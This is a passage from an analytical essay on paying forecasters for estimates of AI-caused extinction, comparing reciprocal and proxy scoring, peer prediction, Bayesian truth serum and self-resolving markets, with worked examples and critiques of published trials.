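Karger and colleagues discuss four reasons why forecasters might not give their best estimate, and suggest remedies for each. One is that forecasters may expect the other group to be biased and copy that bias in their own forecast. In their later report on existential risk, they imagine a team that dismisses its opponents as China hawks obsessed with biological war and simply mirrors their views.

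The proposed remedy is to recruit people whose records make bias unlikely. This works well for next year's elections but less well for extinction, because in the XPT, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk. A forecaster who puts the risk at 10 percent can respect the other group's record and still expect its median forecast to be 1 percent.

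Forecasters might also be lazy. Karger and colleagues propose choosing people who care about their reputation for rigour, requiring everyone to contribute visibly to their group's discussions, and holding a contest within each group for the best explanations, with outside judges. These measures reward work that forecasters can't fake with a lucky guess. The judges can assess logic and check facts, but they can't tell whether an explanation led to the right probability of extinction.

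Collusion is the most obvious way to cheat. A forecaster with a friend in the other group could agree on a number with her, or ask what her group is about to say. Karger and colleagues would hide who belongs to which group, monitor the discussions and use more than two groups. They also suggest comparing a forecaster with randomly chosen members of other groups. This would make any one friend less useful, but it would also bring the method closer to output agreement and make payments depend more on luck. None of these measures prevents forecasters from converging on a well-known number, because they can do that without contacting each other.

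### Whether 50 people will find a private fact

The remaining worry is that forecasters will withhold private information. Suppose a forecaster has read an important article in a language that few people know. The article changes her own estimate, but if she thinks the other group has missed it, she will earn more by forecasting as if she hadn't read it.

Karger and colleagues reply that large groups rarely miss anything. If each of 50 people in the other group has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is

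0.9⁵⁰ = 0.5%.

This calculation is correct, but it depends heavily on forecasters finding or missing the article independently. Suppose there is an even chance that the article is somewhere forecasters might look. If it is, each has a 20 percent chance of finding it, and otherwise nobody finds it. Each person's overall chance is still 10 percent, but the chance that all 50 miss it is now about 50 percent. Forecasters who use the same search engines and read the same newsletters will tend to miss the same things. Outsiders may have no chance of finding some private information, such as what an employee of an AI company has seen of an unreleased model.

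Finding the article also isn't enough, because the forecaster is paid according to the other group's median. If 50 people each independently have a 10 percent chance of finding it, five will find it on average. If those five raise their forecasts and the other 45 don't, the median may barely move. The chance that a majority find it is less than one in a trillion.

So the forecasters who find the article have to persuade the rest of their group, which is why Karger and colleagues want information to flow freely within each group. But the rest of the group is also paid for matching a median. Even if the article convinces them, they should raise their forecasts only if they think the first group has found it, believed it and expects them to have done the same. Both groups could therefore know about the article and still leave it out of their forecasts.

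When people forecast extinction, a forecaster's private information is often a judgement rather than a fact. The two camps in the adversarial collaboration knew each other's arguments and still disagreed. Adding people to the other group makes it more likely that someone finds a missing article, but it doesn't make the group weigh familiar arguments as she does.

### How public information pulls the answers together

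Karger and colleagues also offer a mathematical model in which reciprocal scoring produces honest reports. A forecaster cares partly about the truth and partly about the prize, and loses

α(f − θ)² + π(f − f̄)²,

plus the cost of her effort. Here f is her forecast, θ is the right answer, f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, and α and π are the weights she puts on truth and on the prize. She does best to report a weighted average of her estimate of θ and her estimate of f̄.

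Each forecaster in the model has a single piece of private evidence, which is right on average, and nobody knows anything else. Her best estimate of the answer is therefore what her own evidence indicates. If the others report their evidence honestly, that is also her best estimate of their average, so she reports it because her honest answer is also her best entry for the prize.

The model leaves out anything forecasters know in common. It starts from what economists call an improper prior, which treats every possible answer as equally likely before the evidence arrives. But real forecasters have read the same books and seen the same published estimates. *On the Sources and Value of Information* (Myatt and Wallace, 2008) shows that a belief everyone starts with can enter such a model as one more piece of public evidence. Karger and colleagues built their model on Myatt and Wallace's later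 work, so adding shared information is a natural extension.

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, had already solved a model with one public and one private source. Let y be the answer that the public evidence suggests and x the answer that a forecaster's private evidence suggests. Let a and b be their precisions, which measure how reliable each source is (the precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error). Her honest estimate is

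(ay + bx)/(a + b).

Now let r be the weight she puts on matching others, which in Karger and colleagues' notation is π/(α + π). Suppose the other forecasters put a weight of k on their private evidence and 1 − k on the public evidence. She can't see their private evidence, but she knows the public evidence exactly, so she expects their average to be closer to y than her own honest estimate is. She therefore moves toward y herself. The others reason in the same way, and the only weight at which nobody wants to move further is

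k = b(1 − r)/(a + b(1 − r)).

Suppose the public evidence implies a 1 percent chance of extinction, a forecaster's private evidence implies a 20 percent chance, and the two are equally reliable. The calculation uses log-odds because the model requires a quantity without upper or lower limits.

| Weight on matching others (r) | Weight on private evidence (k) | Her report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 4.8% |
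| 0.5 | 1/3 | 2.9% |
| 0.8 | 1/6 | 1.7% |
| 0.95 | 1/21 | 1.2% |
| Approaching 1 | Approaching 0 | 1.0% |

Her honest estimate is 4.8 percent. If she puts four times as much weight on the prize as on the truth, she reports 1.7 percent, about a third of that estimate.

A forecaster who cares only about the prize can reach 1 percent by reasoning in steps. If the others are honest, she should report 2.2 percent. If they have also worked that out, she should report 1.5 percent, and one more step of the same reasoning takes her to 1.2 percent. The reports of people who stop after a step or two will be less distorted than the model predicts.

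Morris and Shin's solution requires r to be below 1. When r is exactly 1, any number works as long as everyone reports it, as in the example of Anna, Bob and Charlie without a careful forecaster. The public figure's only advantage is that it is easy to find.

Information is rarely entirely public or private. Myatt and Wallace allow for sources that are partly both, such as a report that everyone has read but understood differently. They find that the more public a source is, the more people overweight it relative to its reliability. A published median would therefore influence forecasters more than an equally reliable technical argument that each of them interprets differently.

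### Bigger prizes and more forecasters

In Karger and colleagues' model, a larger prize leads forecasters to do more research. But it also raises r, and once forecasters share public information, that can make research less worthwhile. If a forecaster's concern for the truth stays the same, the benefit she gets from slightly better private evidence is proportional to

(1 − r)/(a + b(1 − r))².

When a equals b, a prize that raises r from zero to 0.8 reduces this benefit by 44 percent, because so little of the evidence affects her report. If the public evidence is only a tenth as reliable as the private evidence, the same prize makes the benefit 2.7 times as large. Large prizes therefore suit questions on which little is publicly known. Extinction from AI may no longer be one, since forecasters can look up dozens of estimates and may weight them heavily.

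Recruiting more forecasters doesn't remove the distortion either. Errors in private evidence tend to cancel out in a large group, but everyone shares the error in the public evidence. If the private evidence points to 20 percent on average, the median of a very large group in the example will be 4.8 percent with honest reports and 1.7 percent with r at 0.8. With r at 0.8, the forecasts will also have only a third of the spread in log-odds that honest reports would have, and a reader could easily mistake that agreement for strong evidence.

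### Which way the estimate moves

An ordinary accuracy prize always pushes an extinction forecast toward zero, while reciprocal scoring pushes it toward the expected consensus, which can be higher or lower than the forecaster's own estimate. If the public evidence in the example had suggested 20 percent and the private evidence 1 percent, the honest estimate would still be 4.8 percent, but with r at 0.8 the forecaster would report 12.8 percent.

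The direction of the distortion depends on whom the forecaster has to predict. A worried researcher who has to match a group of superforecasters has a reason to report less than she believes, and a sceptic who has to match a group of AI safety researchers has a reason to report more. Anyone judging a forecast obtained this way should find out who was in the other group and which estimates were already in circulation. If the forecast is close to a figure everybody knew, it may contain little new information.

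An organiser can limit the damage by asking each forecaster for two numbers, her own probability of extinction and her prediction of the other group's median. Karger and colleagues call this pairing of each long-range question with one about the other group's answer "shadowing". Only the prediction earns the prize, so a forecaster can say that she believes 4.8 percent and expects the others to say 1.7 percent.

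Shadowing removes a forecaster's reason to move her own estimate toward the consensus, but she isn't paid for that estimate. She may research the question to predict the others well, but that research earns her money only to the extent that it helps her guess their answers. Under Bayesian truth serum, people also give their own answers and predict other people's, but they are paid for both, with a bonus for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

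## What trials of reciprocal and proxy scoring found

In theory, forecasters paid to match one another converge on whatever figure they all know. Real forecasters may not reason that far, and they may work harder just because they are being scored. Karger and colleagues ran two studies of reciprocal scoring. The first used questions whose answers soon became known, so the researchers could check whether the method made forecasts less accurate. The second asked about government policies, most of which were never adopted, so nobody could check the answers directly.

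### Ten forecasts for one day in June

In early June 2021, the researchers recruited 1,479 people through Prolific. They dropped those who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers, which left 1,284. Each person forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including new COVID-19 cases in India, the oil price, the S&P 500, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each, participants gave an estimate that they thought the result was equally likely to fall above or below, and four other figures to show how uncertain they were.

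The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups, paid everyone $5 and offered five $100 prizes in each group. In the Brier group, the prizes went to the most accurate forecasters. In the reciprocal group, they went to the people whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the control group, they went to people drawn at random.

| Group | Middle estimate | All five figures | Minutes spent | Sources per question |
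|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 | 1.0 |
| Brier | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 | 1.5 |
| Reciprocal | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 | 1.35 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 | 2.0 |

The figures are medians. The first two columns show error in standard deviations of the control group, so lower is better. Zero is the control group's average error, which a few wildly inaccurate forecasts pushed well above the group's median.

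On the middle estimate, the reciprocal group did as well as the Brier group (p = 0.40) and better than the control group (p = 0.001). The two scored groups also spent about the same amount of time and consulted about the same number of sources. For questions like these, an organiser would lose little by paying people to match a good panel's forecasts instead of waiting for the outcome. She would gain more by choosing better forecasters, since the superforecasters' lead over the Brier group was nearly twice the Brier group's lead over the control group.

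The averages are less clear than the medians. On average, the reciprocal group beat the control group by 0.12 standard deviations. A standard test on the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.08, just short of statistical significance. The median is probably the better guide because a few very bad forecasts affect it far less than the average, but the benefit of scoring was modest by either measure.

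The reciprocal group did worse than the Brier group on all five figures combined (p = 0.03). This result is hard to interpret because the researchers measured error by adding the squared distances between each figure and the actual result. In their example, a forecaster gives 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees for a day that turns out to be 75, so her squared errors total 1,125. If she had written 80 five times, the total would have been only 125, even though she would have been claiming a certainty she didn't have.

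The measure therefore rewards narrow ranges. The Brier group's typical range was narrower than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions and the same on the other two. The Brier group may have scored better only because its members expressed less uncertainty.

### What the first study leaves open

Lehmann objects that participants in the reciprocal group predicted the answers of a separate panel of superforecasters, not each other's. A participant who believes that superforecasters know far more than she does will try to match them by getting the right answer. She would have less reason to do that if she had to match people who know as little as she does. Lehmann therefore considers the experiment closer to a test of proxy scoring, and wonders whether skilled forecasters would be better at colluding.

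The groups' different instructions strengthen this objection. The reciprocal group read that superforecasters are very accurate, so the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. The control group was asked to answer as if talking with friends. Some of the gap between the groups may come from those instructions rather than from the prizes, which averaged only $1.17 per person.

The published medians also give little sign that the reciprocal group, who were paid to match the superforecaster panel, tried to work out what it would say. On seven of the ten questions, their median was further from the superforecasters' than that of the Brier group, who were paid for accuracy. For new cases in India, the superforecasters' median was about 75,000, the Brier group's was 118,000 and the reciprocal group's was 122,000. The differences between the two paid groups are small and may be due to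 chance, but the reciprocal group was no better at matching the panel.

An experiment in which people hardly try to guess the consensus can't show how much guessing it would distort their answers. Any distortion would also have been nearly harmless on these questions, because the latest oil price and last week's case numbers are public and informative, and a forecaster who relies on them too heavily is still roughly right. For extinction, the best-known public numbers are other people's guesses. None of the ten questions was about a rare event or anything more than a month ahead.

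A more relevant experiment would use questions on which the publicly available number is misleading and some participants have better private evidence. An organiser could then judge how much to worry by how much more often the reciprocal group ignored that evidence than the Brier group did.

### Two teams forecast COVID-19 deaths

For the second study, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters in the summer of 2020. Each forecaster predicted total American deaths from COVID-19 in 2020, and then the total under each of 13 policies, including a federal mask mandate, a three-week stay-at-home order and two combinations of policies. They also predicted deaths in 2021, with and without some of the policies. The researchers used reciprocal scoring to set bonuses.

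The teams worked separately for two weeks and ranked the policies in much the same order. Their rankings of lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The agreement isn't surprising, because both teams could read the same epidemiological models and news reports. Part of it also comes from the list of policies. One policy combined the mask mandate, the stay-at-home order and free masks for everyone, so any sensible forecaster would expect it to save at least as many lives as any one of them alone.

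The forecasts of total deaths were much too low.

| | Forecast for 2020 | Forecast for 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 280,000 | 110,000 |
| Figure with a 95% chance of not being exceeded | 450,000 | 300,000 |
| Recorded deaths | 379,000 | 317,000 by 29 September |

The death toll for 2020 was 35 percent higher than the median forecast. By the end of September 2021, recorded deaths for that year had already passed the level that forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance of exceeding. Close agreement between two groups therefore doesn't rule out large errors in both groups' forecasts.

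Reciprocal scoring may not have caused the error. Karger and colleagues had no comparison team paid for accuracy, and they note that the 2020 forecast was similar to other projections made that September. Forecasters paid under the Brier score might have made the same mistake, but that score would have penalised them for it, whereas reciprocal scoring rewarded anyone who expected the other team to make it too.

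The ranking may still have been useful, since people can be wrong about the size of an epidemic and right about which measures reduce it most. Karger and colleagues compared the ranking with later research and got mixed results. The teams ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people near the bottom, and research on 114 areas of Europe also found limits on large gatherings among the least effective measures. But the teams ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, while several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in their study was stricter than most real ones.

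After the tournament, 19 participants answered an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and seven said they had sometimes reported something else. All seven said they did this because their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Four also mentioned biases they expected in the other team, and three mentioned information they thought it lacked.

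Theory predicts those motives, and the platform made them easy to act on by displaying each team's median after the first four days. The seven said their reports differed from their beliefs by 15 percent on average, which Karger and colleagues call minimal. On a forecast of 280,000 deaths, 15 percent is 42,000, more deaths than the teams thought any single policy would prevent. A forecaster who shifted her baseline and policy forecasts equally would have left the estimated effect of each policy almost unchanged, but the survey can't show whether people did that.

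### Predicting others in the XPT

The XPT applied reciprocal scoring to questions about extinction, paying participants for their predictions of others' answers but not for their own answers. Karger and colleagues report in their 2025 paper on the tournament that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. Ranking everyone by how well they predicted others on those questions would therefore put many of the most worried people near the bottom, and the people near the top would tend to give lower estimates of extinction.

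The top scorers' lower estimates would deserve more weight if these people were better forecasters in general. They may be, because predicting what a varied group of people think takes some of the same skills as forecasting, such as seeing a question from several sides. But in the XPT, accuracy on resolved questions was almost unrelated to beliefs about existential risk. If general skill led people to lower estimates, one would expect the more accurate forecasters there to have given somewhat lower estimates too.

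The pattern could also arise without any difference in skill, through the false-consensus effect, in which people assume that others think as they do. Suppose the true median is 1 percent and everyone predicts that the median will equal their own estimate. A sceptic who believes 0.1 percent misses by 0.9 percentage points, and a worried forecaster who believes 20 percent misses by 19. If a $100 prize falls with the square of the error, the sceptic loses less than a cent and the worried forecaster loses $3.61. The sceptic would appear to be the better judge of other people's views, even though neither knows anything about them.

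This happens because the median is close to zero, so a forecast can fall only slightly below it. Measuring the distance in log-odds would make the two errors more similar, at 2.3 for the sceptic and 3.2 for the worried forecaster.

Karger and colleagues prefer a third explanation. They suggest that people look for evidence that supports what they already think, and do so more freely when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. As support, they point out that the most worried participants gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. A simpler explanation also fits this pattern. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable would be expected to give alarming forecasts only for the distant future.

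Worried participants might also have overestimated how convincing others would find the arguments for AI risk. They would then mispredict their colleagues' forecasts but could still be right about AI. A forecaster who notices a real danger before anyone else will usually mispredict the median forecast, especially if she assumes that others have noticed the danger too.

Someone with the individual answers could test some of these explanations. If sceptics underestimated worried people's forecasts by as many log-odds as worried people overestimated sceptics' forecasts, the false-consensus effect would probably be enough to explain the pattern. They could also rank participants by how well they predicted others' forecasts on long-range questions unrelated to catastrophe. If the best predictors also gave low estimates of extinction, the skill explanation would look stronger.

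Until someone has done this, giving more weight to participants who predict others well is risky, because it may favor people whose estimates were already close to the median rather than the best forecasters. That would make the median look better supported than it is.

### Rare events and unresolved questions

Karger said in a 2024 interview with Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He and five colleagues, led by Pavel Atanasov, have since reported an experiment on this problem in *Improving Low-Probability Judgments* (2025). According to Lehmann, people forecast unlikely events significantly more accurately under proxy scoring than when simply asked, and about as accurately as under the Brier score.

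That is more relevant to extinction than the temperature in Sydney. But the Brier score is a weak test for rare events because it barely penalises errors near zero. The result also can't show what proxy scoring does when nobody can check whether the group's consensus is right.

The same experiment compared ways of entering an answer. Menus, in which people make a series of choices between two options, took twice as long as other formats such as text boxes, and more people dropped out when using them. An organiser who wants careful answers about several kinds of extinction should probably let people type a number.

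An earlier trial, by Court and colleagues (2018), was less encouraging. It asked people to predict what films would earn at the Australian box office and paid them more for answers closer to the group's median. Lehmann notes that participants did better than random guessing but were much more accurate on other questions, where the researchers paid them according to the actual result. The two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty, so the payment rule may not explain the gap.

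Other researchers have used proxy scores to find good forecasters rather than to pay them. *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters* (Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock, 2023) scored forecasts on resolved questions against the outcome and forecasts on open questions against an aggregate of other forecasts. In data from past tournaments, the combined score was better than past results alone at predicting which forecasters would turn out to be accurate. The advantage was greatest when few questions had resolved. But Lehmann points out that the proxy scores worked extremely well in one dataset and barely at all in another, and that the paper doesn't explain why.

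His more basic objection to such tests is that the forecasters in those tournaments knew their scores would depend on what happened. Their forecasts therefore can't show what the same people would have said if their scores had depended on agreement, which is what an organiser asking about extinction needs to know.

### Scoring AI forecasts against other models

Lehmann's objection is weaker when the forecaster is an AI model whose training has finished, because the model gives the same answers however they are scored later. In *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes*, Hege and Kutyniok (2026) scored each model's forecasts against an aggregate of other models' forecasts. On existing data, these proxy scores correlated strongly with Brier scores. They predicted a model's future performance almost as well as Brier scores did, and varied much less over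 time.

Proxy scores vary less because they compare forecasts with an aggregate probability rather than an outcome of 1 or 0. Suppose an event has a true chance of 10 percent, and one model forecasts 10 percent and another 30. If the event doesn't happen, the first model gets the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.09. But one time in ten the event happens, and the second model gets the better score, 0.49 against 0.81. If the organiser scores both against an aggregate of 12 percent, the first model gets the better score whether or not the event happens.

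But if the aggregate is 28 percent, the second model always wins. Luck in Brier scores evens out over many questions, but error in the aggregate doesn't if the models make the same kind of error on every question.

How the forecasts were combined made a large difference. Hege and Kutyniok found that plain means and medians could do badly, but that averaging the forecasts in log-odds and then moving the result further from 50 percent worked consistently.

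Researchers can learn how far to push forecasts toward 0 or 100 percent by testing different amounts on questions that resolve. They can't do this for extinction, where such an adjustment can turn 3 percent into 0.1 percent. A method that ranks models well on ordinary questions could therefore set an almost arbitrary target for a forecast of extinction.

Lehmann's objection would also return if developers trained models to get good proxy scores. Such a model would learn to predict other models' answers, and would lose points for using evidence the others had not used.

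### An AI panel as the reference

An organiser could also pay human forecasters to match a panel of AI models. The models would have to be good enough for people to respect their answers, and on short-range questions they now are. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 0.26 in the latest results, which is not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.935).

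The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result, but its superforecasters last answered in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate from those answers.

The organiser would need to choose the models carefully, because a team of all 274 bots in the Metaculus comparison trailed the professionals by 12 points. She would have to choose them by their short-range records, which are a poor guide to accuracy on extinction.

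An AI panel would have a clear advantage over a human group because its models would earn nothing for agreeing. Two groups of people paid to match each other can drift toward a well-known figure because each expects the other to do so. A forecaster would still earn most by reporting the forecast she expects from the panel, so the panel would reduce the distortion without removing it.

But forecasters could put the extinction question to several leading models themselves in a few minutes and submit something close to the average answer. The organiser could keep her choice of models and instructions secret, but unless different models gave very different answers, she would still be paying people to copy a chatbot.

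The most serious problem is errors that the models share. They learn from much of the same text, including the same published estimates of extinction, so a large panel may contain little more information than a single model. If n forecasts are equally reliable and any two of their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.8, ten models are worth 1.2 independent ones, and 274 models are still worth only 1.25. Their answers would be close together, which could easily make the panel look more reliable than it is.

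Suppose the evidence supports a 5 percent chance of extinction, but every model on the panel gives an estimate of 0.5 percent. A forecaster who works out the right answer will earn less than one who copies the panel, and adding more forecasters or models won't correct the error. The models' estimates could just as easily be too high, since their training data also includes a lot of alarming writing about AI. Forecasts of extinction caused by AI call for extra caution because AI companies influence how their models answer questions about AI's dangers.

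Before relying on a panel, an organiser could measure how much the choice of panel matters. She could randomly assign forecasters to predict the answer of either a human panel or an AI panel, and also ask everyone for their own estimate. If the two groups' own estimates were similar but their predictions differed, she would know that the predictions mainly reflected the panel. If their own estimates differed too, thinking about what a panel would say had probably changed the beliefs people reported.

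## Peer prediction, Bayesian truth serum and self-resolving markets

A forecaster who earns money for matching other people has a reason to hide an unusual opinion. Several payment rules try to remove that reason by treating each person's opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Someone who finds an argument for AI risk convincing should think it somewhat more likely that others did too, even if she still expects most of them to disagree with her. If the organiser can work out how much more likely, he can set the payments so that forecasters with a minority opinion expect to earn the most by reporting it honestly.

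### Peer prediction

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) designed peer prediction for uses such as product reviews. A reviewer only says whether her experience was good or bad. From that answer, the organiser calculates the chance that another reviewer will report a good experience. He uses a proper scoring rule to score this forecast against the other reviewer's actual report, and pays the first reviewer based on the score.

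In their example, half of all products are high quality and half are low quality. 85 percent of buyers have a good experience with a high-quality product, and 45 percent do with a low-quality one. A buyer should therefore put the chance that the next buyer has a good experience at 71 percent if her own was good and 54 percent if it was bad.

So even a disappointed buyer thinks the next buyer will probably be satisfied, and a rule that paid for agreement would lead her to report "good". Peer prediction would treat that report as a forecast of 71 percent, although she believes the probability is 54 percent. The table gives her expected logarithmic score, and scores closer to zero are better.

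| Her experience | She reports "good" | She reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | −0.60 | −0.67 |
| Bad | −0.75 | −0.69 |

She does best by telling the truth in both cases, provided the other reviewer tells the truth too. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but there are others. If everyone always reports "good", each reviewer is scored on a 71 percent forecast that the other will say "good", and gets −0.34. A reviewer who alone switched to "bad" would get −0.62. Honest reviewers average −0.63. If the organiser pays $2 plus $1 per unit of score, honest reviewers earn an average of $1.37 each, while reviewers who always say "good" earn $1.66.

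Miller and colleagues suggest having the reviewers fund one another's payments, so that they can't all gain at once. The reviewers then can't all profit from a shared lie, but on average honesty pays no better than the lie. Miller and colleagues also suggest picking the second reviewer at random after the reports are in, and hiring an outside expert to examine suspicious products. An organiser asking about extinction can also pick the second forecaster at random, but no expert can look up the answer.

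### What the organiser has to know

To calculate the 71 and 54 percent, the organiser needs to know how common good products are and how often good and bad products satisfy buyers. A shop can estimate this from thousands of old ratings. For extinction, the organiser would need to know what share of careful forecasters find the evidence alarming in worlds where AI later kills everyone, and what share do in worlds where it doesn't. She has no past cases for estimating the first share, and she can't use our own world to estimate the second because she can't yet tell whether AI will kill everyone in it.

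Respondents who disagree with the organiser's probabilities can earn less by being honest. Suppose a buyer starts out 90 percent sure that a product is of high quality, while the organiser's calculation assumes 50 percent. After a bad experience, the buyer puts the chance that the next buyer will be satisfied at 73 percent. The calculation turns a report of "good" into a forecast of 71 percent and a report of "bad" into one of 54 percent. Since 71 is closer to her own estimate, she expects to earn more by lying. A confident AI sceptic who comes across one worrying result would likewise expect to earn more by calling it reassuring.

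Miller and colleagues propose letting people also report their starting beliefs, preferably before they try the product. Most people an organiser would want to ask about AI have been reading about it for years, so she would have to rely on their memory of what they believed beforehand.

Respondents' knowledge of one another can also give them a reason to misreport. An economist on a mixed review panel may know how computer scientists tend to judge proposals, and so predict their reports better than the organiser's model does. She may then misreport her own opinion to move the model's prediction of those reports closer to her own. Forecasters of AI risk could face the same incentive, because they often know a great deal about how the opposing camp thinks.

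### Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, found a way for the organiser to manage without these numbers. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of respondents will choose each answer. Her own answer then earns

ln(actual share / predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everybody's predictions (the average taken on their logarithms). She gets a second score for her predictions, which is the sum, over all the possible answers, of

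actual share × ln(her predicted share / actual share).

That sum is zero if her predictions are exactly right and negative otherwise.

Suppose respondents are asked whether the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is above 5%. They all predict that 20% of respondents will say yes, but 30% do.

| | Says yes | Says no |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the answer | ln(30/20) = 0.41 | ln(70/80) = −0.13 |
| Score for the prediction | −0.03 | −0.03 |
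| Total | 0.38 | −0.16 |

With 100 respondents, the minority of 30 who said yes wins, and its total gain exactly equals the total loss of the 70 who said no.

But respondents don't know these shares when they answer, so an honest answer has to earn the higher expected reward. Suppose they all start out believing that the evidence will persuade either 30 percent or 10 percent of careful people that the risk is above 5 percent, and that the two cases are equally likely. A respondent who is persuaded now thinks the 30 percent case is three times as likely as the 10 percent case and expects 25 percent of respondents to say yes, while a respondent who isn't persuaded expects 19 percent.

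The persuaded respondent still expects to be outvoted three to one. But she also expects the others to underestimate how many people agree with her, and the rule rewards answers whose popularity is underestimated. If everyone else is honest, the expected scores for the answer are as follows.

| What she believes | Says yes | Says no |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is above 5% | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| The risk is not above 5% | −0.20 | 0.01 |

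Under a rule that paid for agreement, she would say no in both cases.

A high score doesn't show that an answer is right. Prelec and two colleagues later proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one more common than predicted, as the best guess at the truth. In the example, this method would pick "above 5%", even if the answer was surprisingly popular only because a frightening film had persuaded more people than respondents realised. Lehmann reports that later studies found the method little or no better than simpler ways of combining answers.

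The rule also handles probabilities awkwardly, because it treats answers as unrelated labels. An organiser has to divide the scale into ranges, and someone who chooses "5 to 10 percent" gets no credit for being close to "2 to 5 percent". Zhou and colleagues (2019) used truth serum for long-range forecasts of energy prices. Lehmann points out that experts who expected Australian oil prices to rise by 11 to 25 percent, or by more than 50 percent, would have received high scores, while those who expected a rise in between would have received negative scores. He argues that this pattern would not have appeared if the rule's assumptions had held.

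Asking a separate yes-or-no question for every percentage point would give a more precise answer. But Lehmann, discussing a related method, imagines a hundred such questions about a major crisis caused by AI and concludes that they would exhaust the respondents.

### When the camps start from different beliefs

The proof that truth serum rewards honesty assumes a common prior, meaning that respondents start from the same probabilities and disagree only because they have since learned different things. In 1976, the economist Robert Aumann proved that rational people with a common prior can't disagree once their probabilities are common knowledge. Yet the two camps in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk understood each other's arguments and still disagreed. They either started from different probabilities or didn't reason as the truth serum proof requires.

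Without a common prior, the rule can reward a lie. Suppose a worried researcher believes the risk is above 5 percent but expects only 20 percent of respondents to agree. She thinks the others, misled by alarming headlines, will predict that 30 percent will agree. She then expects "yes" to score ln(20/30), or −0.41, and "no" to score ln(80/70), or 0.13, so she expects a higher score if she denies what she believes. Her opinions about the other respondents aren't unreasonable, but they are inconsistent with a common prior, which implies that people who hold a view will, on average, expect others to underestimate how common it is.

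The rule can also stop rewarding honesty when everyone already knows how the panel will answer. On a large panel drawn equally from both camps, every member may correctly predict that half will say yes. Both answers then earn ln(50/50), which is zero, so nobody has a financial reason to answer honestly.

In a small panel, a worried expert may even gain by giving the sceptics' answer. The adversarial collaboration had 11 sceptics and 11 worried experts. If everyone predicts an even split and one worried expert says no, that answer gets 12 of the 22 votes. Because that is more than predicted, she scores 0.09 instead of zero. Prelec's original rule is meant for large groups, though Lehmann lists later versions that work with two or three people under further assumptions.

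An organiser can use the answers she collects to test whether respondents share a common prior. If they began with the same beliefs and interpret evidence in the same way, two respondents who make the same prediction about the group should also give the same answer. If many of the respondents who predict that 40 percent will say yes answer yes and many answer no, the assumption fails. According to Lehmann, no study of truth serum has reported this check, and public datasets from related research suggest that people's starting beliefs often differ widely.

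### A market settled by its last trader

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that can be settled without knowing the outcome. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and enter their own. After each forecast, the market ends with some probability, perhaps 1 in 120. The last trader's forecast then takes the place of the outcome.

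If a trader changed the forecast from a to b and the last forecast is r, her score is

r ln(b/a) + (1 − r) ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)).

Suppose the organiser pays $100 per unit, and a trader raises the forecast of extinction from 2 to 5 percent. She gains $2.58 if the market ends at 6 percent and loses $2.16 if it ends at 1 percent. She and the organiser can settle either amount on the day the market closes.

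The last few traders receive a flat fee instead, because they could otherwise mislead the person who settles the market. Srinivasan and colleagues give the example of a market at 50 percent. The next trader's private evidence will move her estimate to either 49 or 99 percent, and in this case it moves to 49. The trader after her knows almost nothing and will settle the market. Honestly entering 49 percent would earn the first trader a few cents on the scale above, but entering 99 percent would earn her about $64, because the second trader would believe her and enter roughly the same.

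A trader's false forecast has little effect on the final one when many traders with independent evidence come in between. Srinivasan and colleagues calculate how many the organiser needs. Suppose she needs 20 and wants about 100 traders to receive scores. She would give the market a 1 in 120 chance of ending after each forecast, so every trader would have an 85 percent chance of being followed by at least 20 others.

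This design makes a shared lie less attractive than peer prediction does. If all traders enter the same number, those after the first don't move the forecast, so they earn nothing. But under a slightly different rule, which scores each trader against the one a fixed, even number of places later, traders could earn unlimited sums by alternating between 0 and 100 percent.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if traders share a prior, are rational, value every dollar equally, and know that the others are rational and value dollars this way too. The result also requires that traders' evidence be independent given whether the event will happen, and that each trader bring at least a minimum amount of new information, but never conclusive proof.

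The independence condition is hard to meet for extinction forecasts. The last forecast is a good substitute for the truth only because the last trader can draw on what everyone before her knew. If a hundred traders have all read the same few reports, she knows little more than the first trader did. She may also mistake their similar forecasts for a hundred separate pieces of evidence and become far too confident.

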